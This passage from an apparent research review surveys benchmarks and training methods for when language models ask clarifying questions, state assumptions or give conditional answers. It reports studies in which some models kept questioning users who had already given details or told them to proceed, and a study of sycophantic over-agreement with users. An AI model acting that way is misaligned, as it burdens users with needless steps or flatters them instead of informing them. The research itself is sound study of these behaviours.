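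The exact rates deserve some caution. The models' task was to answer the questions directly, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. The judge, GPT-5 nano, also labeled replies inconsistently. According to its labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked for clarification on about 0.3%. At least 99.2% of its replies should therefore have been labeled as answers with no question or refusal, but only 91.7% were. Even if all the other replies contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than a tenth of the time. It is also unclear which Claude models were tested, since the main text names versions 3.5 and one appendix table lists versions 4.5.

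### Real requests with the details removed

AmbigQA contains short factual questions, and most of the ambiguity concerns which film, year or person the user means. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, introduced VagueBench, a test that comes closer to what people ask an assistant. They started with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant and kept the 5% that were complete enough to answer without asking the user anything. They then made two vaguer versions of each. One hid the user's goal but kept the details, for instance changing "summarize" to "work on". The other removed most of the details too. In one example, a user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and with a private room. The vaguest version of that request is "Palo Alto Japanese food".

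The test set has 250 complete requests and both vague versions of each. GPT-5.4 asked a clarifying question on 1.6% of the requests with a hidden goal and 10.8% of the vaguest ones, the highest rate of any model without special prompting or training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and 3.6%. Four open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, asked equally often when the goal was hidden and when the request was complete (1.6%).

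Zhang and colleagues also told Qwen3.5-27B that it could ask a question when it thought one was necessary. It then asked about 38.4% of the requests with a hidden goal and 47.2% of the vaguest ones, but also about 42.8% of the complete ones. The instruction made the model ask more without making it much better at choosing when to ask. Similarly, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models merely prompted to clarify either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The low rates don't seem to be fixed, though, because a version of Qwen3.5-27B that Zhang and colleagues trained to ask did so for about 90% of the vague requests and 5.2% of the complete ones.

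To check that the vague requests called for a question, Zhang and colleagues showed 100 of them to two graduate students. The students chose to ask a question for 96% and 98% of the requests with a hidden goal, and for nearly all of the vaguest ones. Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with roughly 2% for Qwen3.5-27B. The comparison is unfair to the model because the students saw the complete request beside the vague one and judged whether the gap justified a question, while the model was given only the vague one. A person who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might well have listed some restaurants.

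### Users who give unhelpful replies

One question may not be enough if the user's reply is vague or wrong. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,020 ambiguous requests, nearly all written by language models. It continued each conversation with six kinds of user reply, giving 6,120 dialogues. For example, when the assistant asks for details of a three-day trip, a precise user names Kyoto, the dates and a budget of $800. Four others reply vaguely, change the subject, contradict themselves or get a fact wrong (one wants to see the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto). The sixth refuses and says "Just make the plan for me." The assistant should answer the precise user and the one who refuses, and ask the other four again.

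Ten models chose correctly in 57.9% to 77.1% of cases, but they made different mistakes. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 96.6% of the precise users but asked only 36.5% of the vague ones again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 94.8% of the vague users again but answered only 36.8% of the precise users and 35.6% of those who refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered just 14.5% of those who refused. Luo and colleagues stress that models tend to answer too early, but their figures also show that several models kept questioning people who had already given the details or had asked the model to go ahead.

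Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the conversation gets longer. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87.4% on the first turn to 20.9% on the third, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89.4% to 64.4% on the second turn and then rose to 79.7% on the third. Only the four kinds of user who need another question have a third turn, so some of the change comes from the mix of users rather than the length of the conversation.

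GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions and on about four in five of the opening requests in ClarifyMT-Bench. The two tests used different questions, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap. In ClarifyMT-Bench, Luo and colleagues told the models to decide whether to answer or to ask, and to begin every reply with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". An asking rate therefore describes how a model behaves under particular instructions, and a low rate doesn't mean that the model can't ask.

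### Agents that can look things up

A coding agent can often find a missing detail by reading the code, so it has to work out which facts only the user can supply. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 real software problems that human reviewers had judged to be well described. GPT-4o shortened each description, mainly by cutting code snippets and error messages. Agents then tried to fix each problem using the full description, the short one alone, or the short one with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full text.

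Asking raised every model's share of problems solved, by up to 74% compared with the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their success rate with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to make questions compulsory to get these results, because the agents otherwise hardly ever asked.

In a second experiment, each agent received either the full description or the short one and could ask questions. Neutral instructions said that it could ask if anything was unclear, moderate ones told it to check that it had all the necessary information, and strong ones said that asking was critical to success. Each table cell gives the share of short descriptions that led to a question, then the share of full descriptions that did.

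| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The same instructions had opposite effects on different models. Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at choosing when to ask, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. A developer who keeps the same instruction about clarifying questions when changing models could get very different behaviour.

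The agents' questions also differed in quality. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about things they couldn't find there, such as how the program was supposed to behave. DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, often about implementation details that a user wouldn't know. Llama 3.1 70B asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little from the replies.

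An agent also has to use what it learns. When required to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per problem, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, and obtained slightly more information. But after the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, point to the same weakness in conversations. They trained a detector on the internal activity of open-weight models to recognise when a question couldn't yet be answered, and used it to decide when the model should ask. The results were close to those of a system that was told exactly when information was missing, but across four models the detector did not reliably improve on ordinary replies. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining problem is how models use the clarification they receive.

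Newer agents ask more often, but seldom about the gaps that are hardest to notice. *AM-Bench* covers 48 tasks and five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. The agents asked for information in 31.8% of runs when the instructions left out the goal, 15.6% when context was missing (such as which data source to use), and 4.9% when a constraint was missing (such as a ban on opening certain files). An agent can't easily continue without a goal, but it can finish the job without knowing about a constraint, just as a model can answer the ibuprofen question without knowing about a blood thinner.

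*AM-Bench* also estimated how much those questions could have helped, by assuming that runs in which the agent asked would succeed as often as the same agent did with full instructions. On that assumption, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints. How often agents asked also varied with the software that connects the model to its tools. With a program called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three programs.

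At least one model from late 2026 does ask regularly, namely GPT-6.1 Sol in the planning tasks of Tang, Fan and colleagues.

### Good replies that count as failures

Most of these tests give credit only for asking a question, not for other ways of dealing with a missing fact. Su and Cardie's judge could label a reply as a refusal, a question or an answer. An answer that listed the start dates of MasterChef Junior in both countries would have counted as an ordinary answer, even though it serves every user who asks. ClarifyMT-Bench forces a choice between answering and asking.

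Zhang and colleagues' judge is stricter still, since it counts a reply as an answer if it gives substantive advice and then adds an optional question. In the worked example, recommending paracetamol and asking about blood thinners in the same message was better than only asking, but VagueBench would most likely record it as a failure to ask. A conditional answer could then lose marks again, because the test also scores the final answer against the user's hidden details and penalises details that aren't among them, so every branch written for a different user could count against the model.

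Wen and colleagues removed details from the questions they gave their research agents and counted stated assumptions separately from requests for clarification. On the most heavily cut versions of one question set, the agent DR Tulu asked for clarification in 1% of runs but stated an assumption in 51%. A test that counted only requests for clarification would have classed the other 99% of runs as silent guesses. On the other two sets, DR Tulu stated an assumption in only about 13% of runs and gave no sign of noticing the missing details in about 86%. GPT-5.4 asked more often, in 13% to 18% of runs on the most heavily cut questions, but it too usually gave no sign of noticing.

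### Deleted facts that don't matter

Deleting a detail from a request doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. Wen and colleagues took a question about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy and removed the mention of the operation. DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But when they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, the score stayed at a perfect 1.0. When they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in a third question, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

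Asking about the severity of the eczema would have wasted the user's time, but VagueBench would reward a question like that because it treats asking as the correct response to every vague request. Its students' judgements give some support for this approach, but a reader who can see the missing details may think a question is justified even when a good general answer was possible. Ambig-SWE has firmer evidence that its deletions mattered, since agents solved fewer problems without the missing text. That evidence applies to the problems as a whole, though, and some agents still fixed individual ones by exploring the code or guessing correctly.

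These tests also count all mistakes equally. A model that asked about only 5% of incomplete requests could serve its users well if those were the dangerous 5%, but it would have the same overall asking rate as a model that asked about a random 5%.

### Simulated users who always reply

Simulated users make asking look more useful than it may be in practice. In VagueBench, the simulated user gives a short, accurate reply to every question that matches a hidden detail. If one question covers several details, it supplies them all. If a question matches nothing, it says something like "you decide for me", but it never abandons the conversation. Zhang and colleagues say their reported gains are probably an upper bound for this reason. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also say their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. It could even tell the agent which files to change, and someone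 reporting a bug might not know that.

The difficult users in ClarifyMT-Bench are a partial remedy, but Luo and colleagues generated their replies in advance. Each reply responds to a scripted question, so the benchmark doesn't show how a user would react to the tested model's own question. Users might have given fewer vague replies if the question had been clearer, or ended the conversation if it had annoyed them.

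This weakness affects the measured gains from asking, but not the counts of how often a model asks in its first reply. The simulated user has said nothing beyond the request at that point, so the weakness doesn't affect the low rates in VagueBench and in Su and Cardie's test. The affected gains include the improvement of up to 74% in Ambig-SWE, where an agent's questions always reached a simulated user who had the full description and was ready to reply.

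## Whether models can state their assumptions and write conditional answers

A model can state its assumptions or write a conditional answer without waiting for the user to reply, but it must first identify what it is assuming. It can write "I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner" only if it recognises that its advice depends on whether the user takes one. If it misses an assumption, the user may find no other sign of it. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the AI agents' reports fitted the original questions less well. The cited sources still supported the reports' claims about as often as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the poorer fit.

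### Assumptions in finished code

Silent assumptions are convenient to study in software, because writing a program means settling details that the request leaves open. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, calls an assumption implicit if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently on some input.

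Wu's main example is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and issues a session token, which keeps the user logged in. A typical program written by a language model makes at least five assumptions:

- It scrambles stored passwords with MD5, an old method that is no longer secure.
- It issues login tokens that never expire.
- After three failed attempts, it raises a generic error.
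- It keeps the record of who is logged in only in memory, so a restart erases it.
- It searches its records one at a time, which gets slower as they grow.

This program could pass a test that only checks whether the right password works. Wu's tool, AssumptionMiner, lists the assumptions beside the code. In the example, the developer accepts four of them and replaces MD5 with bcrypt, a safer method. The tool then rewrites only the password-handling code.

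A plain yes to the ibuprofen question fits the same definition. The user hasn't mentioned blood thinners, the reply suits someone who takes none, and a different reply would suit someone who does. But assumptions are probably harder to find in advice than in code, because a careful reader can find the MD5 step in the code, while the plain yes doesn't mention blood thinners at all.

Wu tested the tool on 180 programming tasks, for which GPT-4o had listed 676 assumptions. Two developers checked the list for 30 of the tasks, which left 109 verified assumptions. Wu scored the tool with F1, which combines precision, the share of the tool's reported assumptions that match the list, and recall, the share of the list that the tool reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. A combination of two open-weight models reached a precision of 0.810 and a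 recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816. GPT-4o scored 0.884, but it was scored against the list it had produced itself.

An F1 of 0.816 is much less impressive than it looks, because a program could score about as high without reading the code. A reported assumption counts as a match if it falls into the right one of six broad categories, such as error handling or performance, even if it describes a different decision. Four of the six categories each occur in 75% to 86% of the tasks. A program that always reported one assumption from each of those four would make 720 guesses and get about 572 right, for an F1 of about 0.82.

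When the description also had to name the same design decision, the F1 of the two combined models fell to 0.662. At that score, they found about 450 of the 676 assumptions, and about a third of what they reported matched nothing on the list. This F1 is approximate because a computed similarity score decided whether two descriptions matched, and it agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. The benchmark also contains just five security assumptions, so it provides little evidence of how often models would notice a problem like MD5.

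Models seldom write these assumptions down unprompted. One of Wu's baselines searched for them in the code's comments, and its F1 on the stricter measure was 0.079. In a preliminary test on the 30 checked tasks, asking a model to list the decisions in finished code gave an F1 of 0.59 on the looser measure, while asking what it would want to know before coding gave 0.37. Wu attributes the difference to the questions being about what might matter rather than what the model had decided. The scoring also favoured the first method, since a useful question about anything missing from the list counted as a mistake. Still, a model may spot its assumptions more easily if it drafts an answer first and then inspects the draft.

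Changing one assumption can also invalidate other parts of an answer. Wu had the tool replace one assumption per task and rewrite only the affected code. The edits were smaller than with any other method, but a sixth of the programs no longer compiled. Programs that a model had rewritten from scratch always compiled. In the login example, switching to bcrypt broke the code that handled wrong passwords.

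### Noticing open decisions before answering

A question about data can leave several decisions open. For instance, "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" doesn't specify whether to compare the number of withdrawals or the total amount withdrawn. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, tested whether models notice such decisions before writing a program to answer the question. Each model listed the decisions it considered open and, for each one, wrote the assumption it would make without clarification and a clarifying question. Another model answered these questions using a reference program that represented what the user wanted, and the first model then wrote its own program.

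Getting answers to their clarifying questions improved accuracy for all twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 72.4% to 81.7% and GPT-5.4-mini from 37.9% to 66.4%. For four models, Hu and colleagues also examined the problems the models still got wrong. On these, the models had raised 75.1% of the decisions in the reference program, and 84.2% of what they raised concerned one of those decisions. Each clarifying question included the assumption the model would otherwise make, so these figures also indicate how complete a list of stated assumptions would have been.

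The table gives the results for each model, in percent.

| Model | Raised, when the input gave some clue | Raised, when it gave no clue | Remaining failures due to a decision the model never raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 86.0 | 56.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3 | 53.9 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.5 | 51.3 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8 | 47.5 | 72.2 |

Every model missed far more decisions when the input gave no clue, probably because models find open decisions largely by reading the wording. A model can tell from the word "most" that it needs to choose a measure, but the request contains no sign that the table might include a summary row that shouldn't count as a district. The model has to recall that tables often contain such rows. Similarly, it has to think of blood thinners from its medical knowledge.

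But models can miss a decision even when there is a clue to it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a model asked sensible questions about matters such as ties and missing values but never asked which quantity "top" should rank by. Only about a sixth of the decisions had no clue, so roughly two-thirds of those the models missed had one. A user who reads two correct assumptions about ties and missing values may well conclude, mistakenly, that the model has covered everything.

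These rates cover only the questions that the models got wrong, so the models probably raised a larger share of the open decisions overall. But the instructions also gave them a checklist of five kinds of decision, such as which records to include and what to do about missing values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 75.0% with the checklist, but only to 65.2% with a general instruction to raise open decisions. A checklist tells the model what to look for when the user's wording gives no clue. For ibuprofen, the NHS's list of people the drug may not suit is already such a checklist.

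### Whether the stated assumption is the one behind the answer

A model could also state a plausible assumption that had no effect on its answer. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, but for assumptions about what users want, such as comfort or information, rather than facts such as their medicines. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with the user. The researchers asked models to describe the three most likely kinds of person behind a message. They also asked the models to score the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including how much the user was seeking validation, emotional support or information.

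The descriptions were only moderately convincing. When annotators chose the best of a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses, they picked the first more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When people posted to ask whether they were in the wrong, more than a quarter of the responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro included the phrase "seeking validation".

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the scores corresponded to anything inside a model by training linear probes, simple formulas that predict a score from the model's internal activity as it reads a message. They then altered that activity in two Llama models, pushing it towards a higher or lower score, and measured how the replies changed. Pushing it towards dimensions such as "seeking emotional support" made the replies more validating, and pushing it towards dimensions such as "seeking information" made them less so. Pushing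 it towards "seeking objectivity" made the replies less direct, contrary to the prediction.

This is good evidence that the scores are related to something that affects the replies, but it doesn't show that a model can report its own assumptions. For many of the probes, GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the scores, while the internal activity came from Llama. A score can therefore predict and steer Llama's behaviour without Llama reporting anything about itself. When the smaller Llama model scored the messages itself, its scores were too poor to be useful even for predicting its own activity. Cheng and colleagues also caution that the probes may have picked up features of the wording that accompany the assumptions. Steering had little effect on factual questions or on questions containing false beliefs about cancer, which are closer to the ibuprofen case.

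Cheng and colleagues found that having a model score the user first could make its next reply more sycophantic. Asking a model to state its assumptions before answering may therefore change its advice as well as show what the advice depends on.

For the user on apixaban, it matters little whether a stated assumption accurately describes the model's internal workings. "I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner" is a useful warning as long as the advice is wrong for people who take one. Wu's definition also doesn't require knowledge of the model's internal workings, because it depends only on how the code behaves. An accurate report of those workings matters more when an assumption affects the tone or emphasis of a reply. If a model assumes that someone wants comfort, that person can't easily tell what it would have written if it had assumed they wanted an honest opinion.

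### Writing an answer for each condition

A conditional answer is harder to write than a stated assumption, because the model has to find the condition and give correct advice both for when it holds and for when it doesn't. An early benchmark, *ConditionalQA* (2021), tested whether models could find conditions in a document that contained all of them. The model received the document, a description of someone's situation and a question such as "Can I get this benefit?" It had to answer the question and list every passage containing a requirement that the description didn't mention. If the answer needed no further conditions, the correct list was empty.

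*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both parts. Its 2,000 questions, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later used to test REVOIR, come with passages from Wikipedia. Each question has a reference solution that lists a set of conditions, the answer under each one, and the passages that support that answer. One question is when the United States left the gold standard. The answer is 1933 if the user means the end of domestic convertibility, 1968 if they mean the repeal of the requirement to hold gold reserves, and 1971 if they mean the end of international convertibility. GPT-4o drafted the reference solutions, and human annotators checked them and sent back those that needed more work.

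Li and colleagues had eight models write their own conditions and answers, and a language model scored these against the references from 0 to 1. They also had the models answer without conditions and, separately, with the reference conditions supplied. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Score for its own conditions | Answers without conditions | Answers with its own conditions | Answers with reference conditions |
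|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-Plus | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Across all eight models, answers scored an average of 0.20 without conditions, 0.32 with the model's own conditions and 0.39 with the reference conditions. The increase from 0.20 to 0.32 probably overstates the benefit to a user, because the references usually contain more than one answer. A reply that gives only 1971 loses marks even if 1971 is what the user wanted. GPT-4o's scores are also high partly because it helped write the references.

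The second increase better shows where the difficulty lies. GLM4-Plus and Qwen2.5 improved by 0.11 when they received the right conditions, so finding the conditions was part of their problem. GPT-4o improved very little. Even with the reference conditions, no model scored above 0.57, which suggests that writing the right answer for each condition was also difficult. GPT-4o gave slightly fewer answers per question than the references, while GLM4-Plus gave about one too many. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

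More branches don't help if the model lacks the facts to fill them in. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that models' direct answers were often wrong because of missing factual knowledge rather than ambiguity, and that abstaining was the better strategy in those cases. In the *Jungle Book* example from Tang, Tomov and colleagues, a model with information only about the 2016 film can't write a correct branch for the 1967 one.

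Training can teach a model to offer several answers only when a request is ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list up to five interpretations of a request with an answer to each. Given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. For ambiguous requests, the training rewarded recall, the share of valid answers the model covered. For clear requests, it rewarded precision, so unnecessary answers lowered the reward. The trained model covered more of the valid answers than the other methods tested in the paper.

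This reward doesn't discourage long lists when a request is ambiguous. The ambiguous questions in Saparina and Lapata's two training sets had just over two valid answers on average. For a question with two valid answers, a model could give both, add three useless ones and still receive the full reward, but the user would have to read all five. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more than five interpretations.

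*MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the model answers from retrieved documents, sets a lower limit on the number of full branches. Its target replies give a short answer for each option when there are two or three, and only name the options when there are four to eight. In both cases, they end by asking the user for more information. With more than eight options, they just ask what kind of thing the user means. These cut-offs are design targets, so they aren't evidence of how much people will read. However, participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' menu experiment also tended to list short menus and ask about long ones. Under this scheme, a reply to the ibuprofen question would give both branches and then ask whether the user takes a blood thinner.

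### Asking compared with branching

In 2024, Herlihy and colleagues directly compared asking and branching, using GPT-4 to recommend films. Each user had four requirements (genre, release period, audience and running time), and the first message revealed all, some or none of them. GPT-4 was given one of three system prompts (standing instructions the user doesn't see). The first was the default. The second told it to ask about up to three of the most relevant missing factors, and the third told it to identify the important missing factors and give a plausible response for each. If GPT-4 recommended films straight away, the test ended. If it asked questions, a simulated user answered them and GPT-4 then replied under the default prompt.

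Each reply's utility score was the average share of the four requirements that its films met. Asking a question scored zero on the first turn, because it produced no recommendations, but did much better on the second. The advantage was largest when the user's first message had revealed at most one requirement. Conditional answers scored lower than direct ones on the first turn.

Herlihy and colleagues also tried gentler instructions. Telling GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information changed its behaviour very little. When the first message contained little information, GPT-4 gave the best recommendations if it was told to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly. But in those cases it tended to ask more than three questions, and the simulated user answered them.

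The researchers measured the user's effort by the number of words in the first reply. Replies that asked questions were the shortest on average, however much the user had revealed. When the message revealed little, direct answers were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and extra films. When the message revealed everything, conditional answers were the longest, because they still went through many options. This measure understates the effort of answering questions, because it leaves out the user's typing and the recommendations that follow.

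The utility score also puts conditional answers at a disadvantage. Suppose a reply offers one film in each of five genres and the user wants horror. Based on genre alone, the reply scores 0.2 because only one of the five films is horror. A user who reads the headings and picks the horror film gets the right genre, but the reply's score equals the average result of picking a film at random.

Newer tests have used scores that favour branching. Saparina and Lapata included a model trained to ask clarifying questions in their comparison, but measured how many valid answers a reply covered. In the REVOIR tests, where one model did best by listing several answers instead of asking, the judge in effect scored replies as if users always find the branch that applies to them. Real users probably choose better than at random but not perfectly, so neither kind of score can settle whether asking or branching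 serves them better.

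## Why training discourages questions and what changes it

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of single replies, and some researchers suspect that this teaches the models to answer when they should ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, trace the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method. Their explanation has four steps:

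1. Raters read a conversation up to the user's latest message and rank several possible replies.
2. If one reply answers and another asks a question, the answer looks complete even when it rests on a guess. The question has given the user nothing yet, and the raters never see the answer it would have led to.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings, so it scores answers above questions.
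4. Developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, and it learns to answer.

The raters' own circumstances could add to the effect. Most raters who compare replies to the ibuprofen question probably don't take a blood thinner, so they would see nothing wrong with a plain yes.

Step 1 describes ordinary practice, and tests have measured how seldom the resulting models ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi say they "speculate" that the two are linked. They had a reward model built from 3.8 million single-turn comparisons rank clarifying questions, then trained three small models on its rankings. One model's score rose by 2.4 points, and the other two changed by less than one point. This suggests that such a reward model is poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. The test doesn't show that the reward model favors answers over questions, because the model only compared questions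 with each other.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues, who built VagueBench, also blame RLHF. They point out that larger models asked no more often than smaller ones, and that a single instruction made Qwen3.5-27B ask far more. The model could therefore ask but usually didn't, though it might have learned this habit at another stage of training, such as when it learned to imitate sample answers from developers. Neither group measured how often a model asks before and after RLHF, which would help test the explanation. Researchers could also compare the scores a reward model gives to a clarifying question and a direct answer to the same incomplete request, which neither group did.

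### Judging the answer that follows the question

As a remedy, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that each rater reply to the model's question, read the answer that follows and judge whether it is the one they wanted. The researchers call these judgements double-turn preferences.

Suppose five people ask "How long does a football game last?" Three mean association football (90 minutes) and two mean American football (60 minutes). If the five compared the reply "90 minutes" with a clarifying question in the ordinary way, the reply could win by three votes to two, because three of them already have what they wanted. Under the double-turn method, all five first answer the question "Do you mean association football or American football?" If the model then gives each of them the right length, the question scores 1 and beats the "90 minutes" reply, which scores 0.6 because it is right for three of the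 five.

A bad question scores no higher than a direct answer. If the model asked "Do you mean professional or amateur football?", it would probably still answer 90 minutes to everyone and score 0.6. The method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer, so the direct answer would win. Even the good question would score only 0.6 if the model ignored the replies and answered 90 minutes to the fans of American football too.

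In the experiment, language models served as the raters. The researchers took factual questions for which annotators had found one or more correct answers, and created one simulated user per answer. A rare meaning therefore counted as much as a common one, which made asking a clarifying question look more valuable.

The table shows the results on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The F1 scores, in percent, compare the answers the simulated users received with the answers they wanted.

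| Method | Model turns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 1.56 to 1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

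Double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But part of the advantage of asking over answering directly may come from hints in the simulated user's replies. With Llama 3, asking raised the score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, although these had only one meaning. The simulated user was given the correct answer, and the researchers discarded its replies only if they contained that answer. The remaining replies could still include hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

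The models that chose whether to ask kept only about a third of the gain, and they were poor at choosing when to ask. Llama 2's decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. It did better at recognising when its direct answer would be right (61.9%, compared with 55.4% at random).

The researchers had used one model to ask questions and another to answer. When they merged the two, as a single chatbot would require, the models that always asked also lost 1.9 to 4.1 points of accuracy.

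### Rewarding questions for what they uncover

Later methods reward each question for the information it obtains. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used writing tasks designed by professionals in 25 fields, such as planning maths lessons for seven-year-olds. The model received the goal and the background facts, but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished document. It could ask up to five questions of a simulated user who had the hidden text. A question earned 1 if the user needed any hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

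After the model asked its questions, GPT-4o wrote the document, and a judge scored it by the share of hidden requirements it met. The small Qwen-2.5-7B model scored 0.50 before training and 0.65 after. Training it to imitate sample conversations instead lowered the score to 0.46. Three annotators also compared the trained model's questions with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%.

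Those questions might not suit a real user. One question for the maths lessons began "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which a teacher might ask the model. The simulated user could answer because it had access to the recommended procedure, but many people ask for help because they don't know the procedure. The annotators wouldn't have penalised such questions, since they judged how well each one would inspire a brainstorming session.

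The reward also doesn't penalize asking or check whether the fact changes the document. All the tasks were incomplete, so the results don't show how often the model asks needless questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* presents a method for agents that use tools such as booking systems. It rewards a narrower set of questions, those that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make the agent's later actions more reliable.

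Zhang, Bao and colleagues built both a price for asking and the quality of the final answer into their training method, DialogGRPO. It works on conversations prepared in advance:

1. A strong model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions for an incomplete request.
2. A simulated user answers each one. The program records which facts each question uncovered and repeats the process from there, producing a map of possible conversations.
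3. Each question gets a reward with two parts. One is a bonus for the facts it uncovered at once. The other is the average quality of the final answers reached from that point, minus a penalty for each further turn.
4. The program compares each question with the alternatives at the same point, using *A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *R* is the question's reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group.
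5. The chatbot learns to imitate the questions, giving each one a weight of exp(*A*/*β*), where *β* is a setting that controls how strongly it favours the best ones.

Suppose three questions about "Palo Alto Japanese food" receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their values of *A* are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If *β* is 1, their weights are about 3.4, 1 and 0.3, so the best question counts about 12 times as much as the worst.

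This training raised Qwen3.5-27B's asking rate on vague requests from about 2% to about 90%, and the model asked needless questions on 5.2% of complete requests. Much simpler training achieved most of that gain. When the researchers had the model imitate only the best conversations on the map, it asked questions on 82.0% to 85.6% of vague requests and 6.4% of complete ones. DialogGRPO matched or slightly exceeded the original model on six general tests of coding, mathematics and knowledge, so there was no sign of lost ability.

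The answers improved too, but asking may not be the main reason. VagueBench's score for the final answer rose from 0.49 to 0.64 when the request left out the user's goal, and from 0.38 to 0.67 for the vaguest requests. It also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, where the model hardly ever asked questions, so the training must have improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by teaching the model to address each stated detail. The vaguest requests were the only ones whose scores rose clearly more than those for complete requests.

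The conversations can also become long. The vaguest requests left out about five pieces of information on average, and the trained model uncovered 0.87 per question, so recovering everything would take five or six questions. The training only partly generalized to other kinds of request. On ambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA, the trained model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

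### Giving the search for gaps to a separate agent

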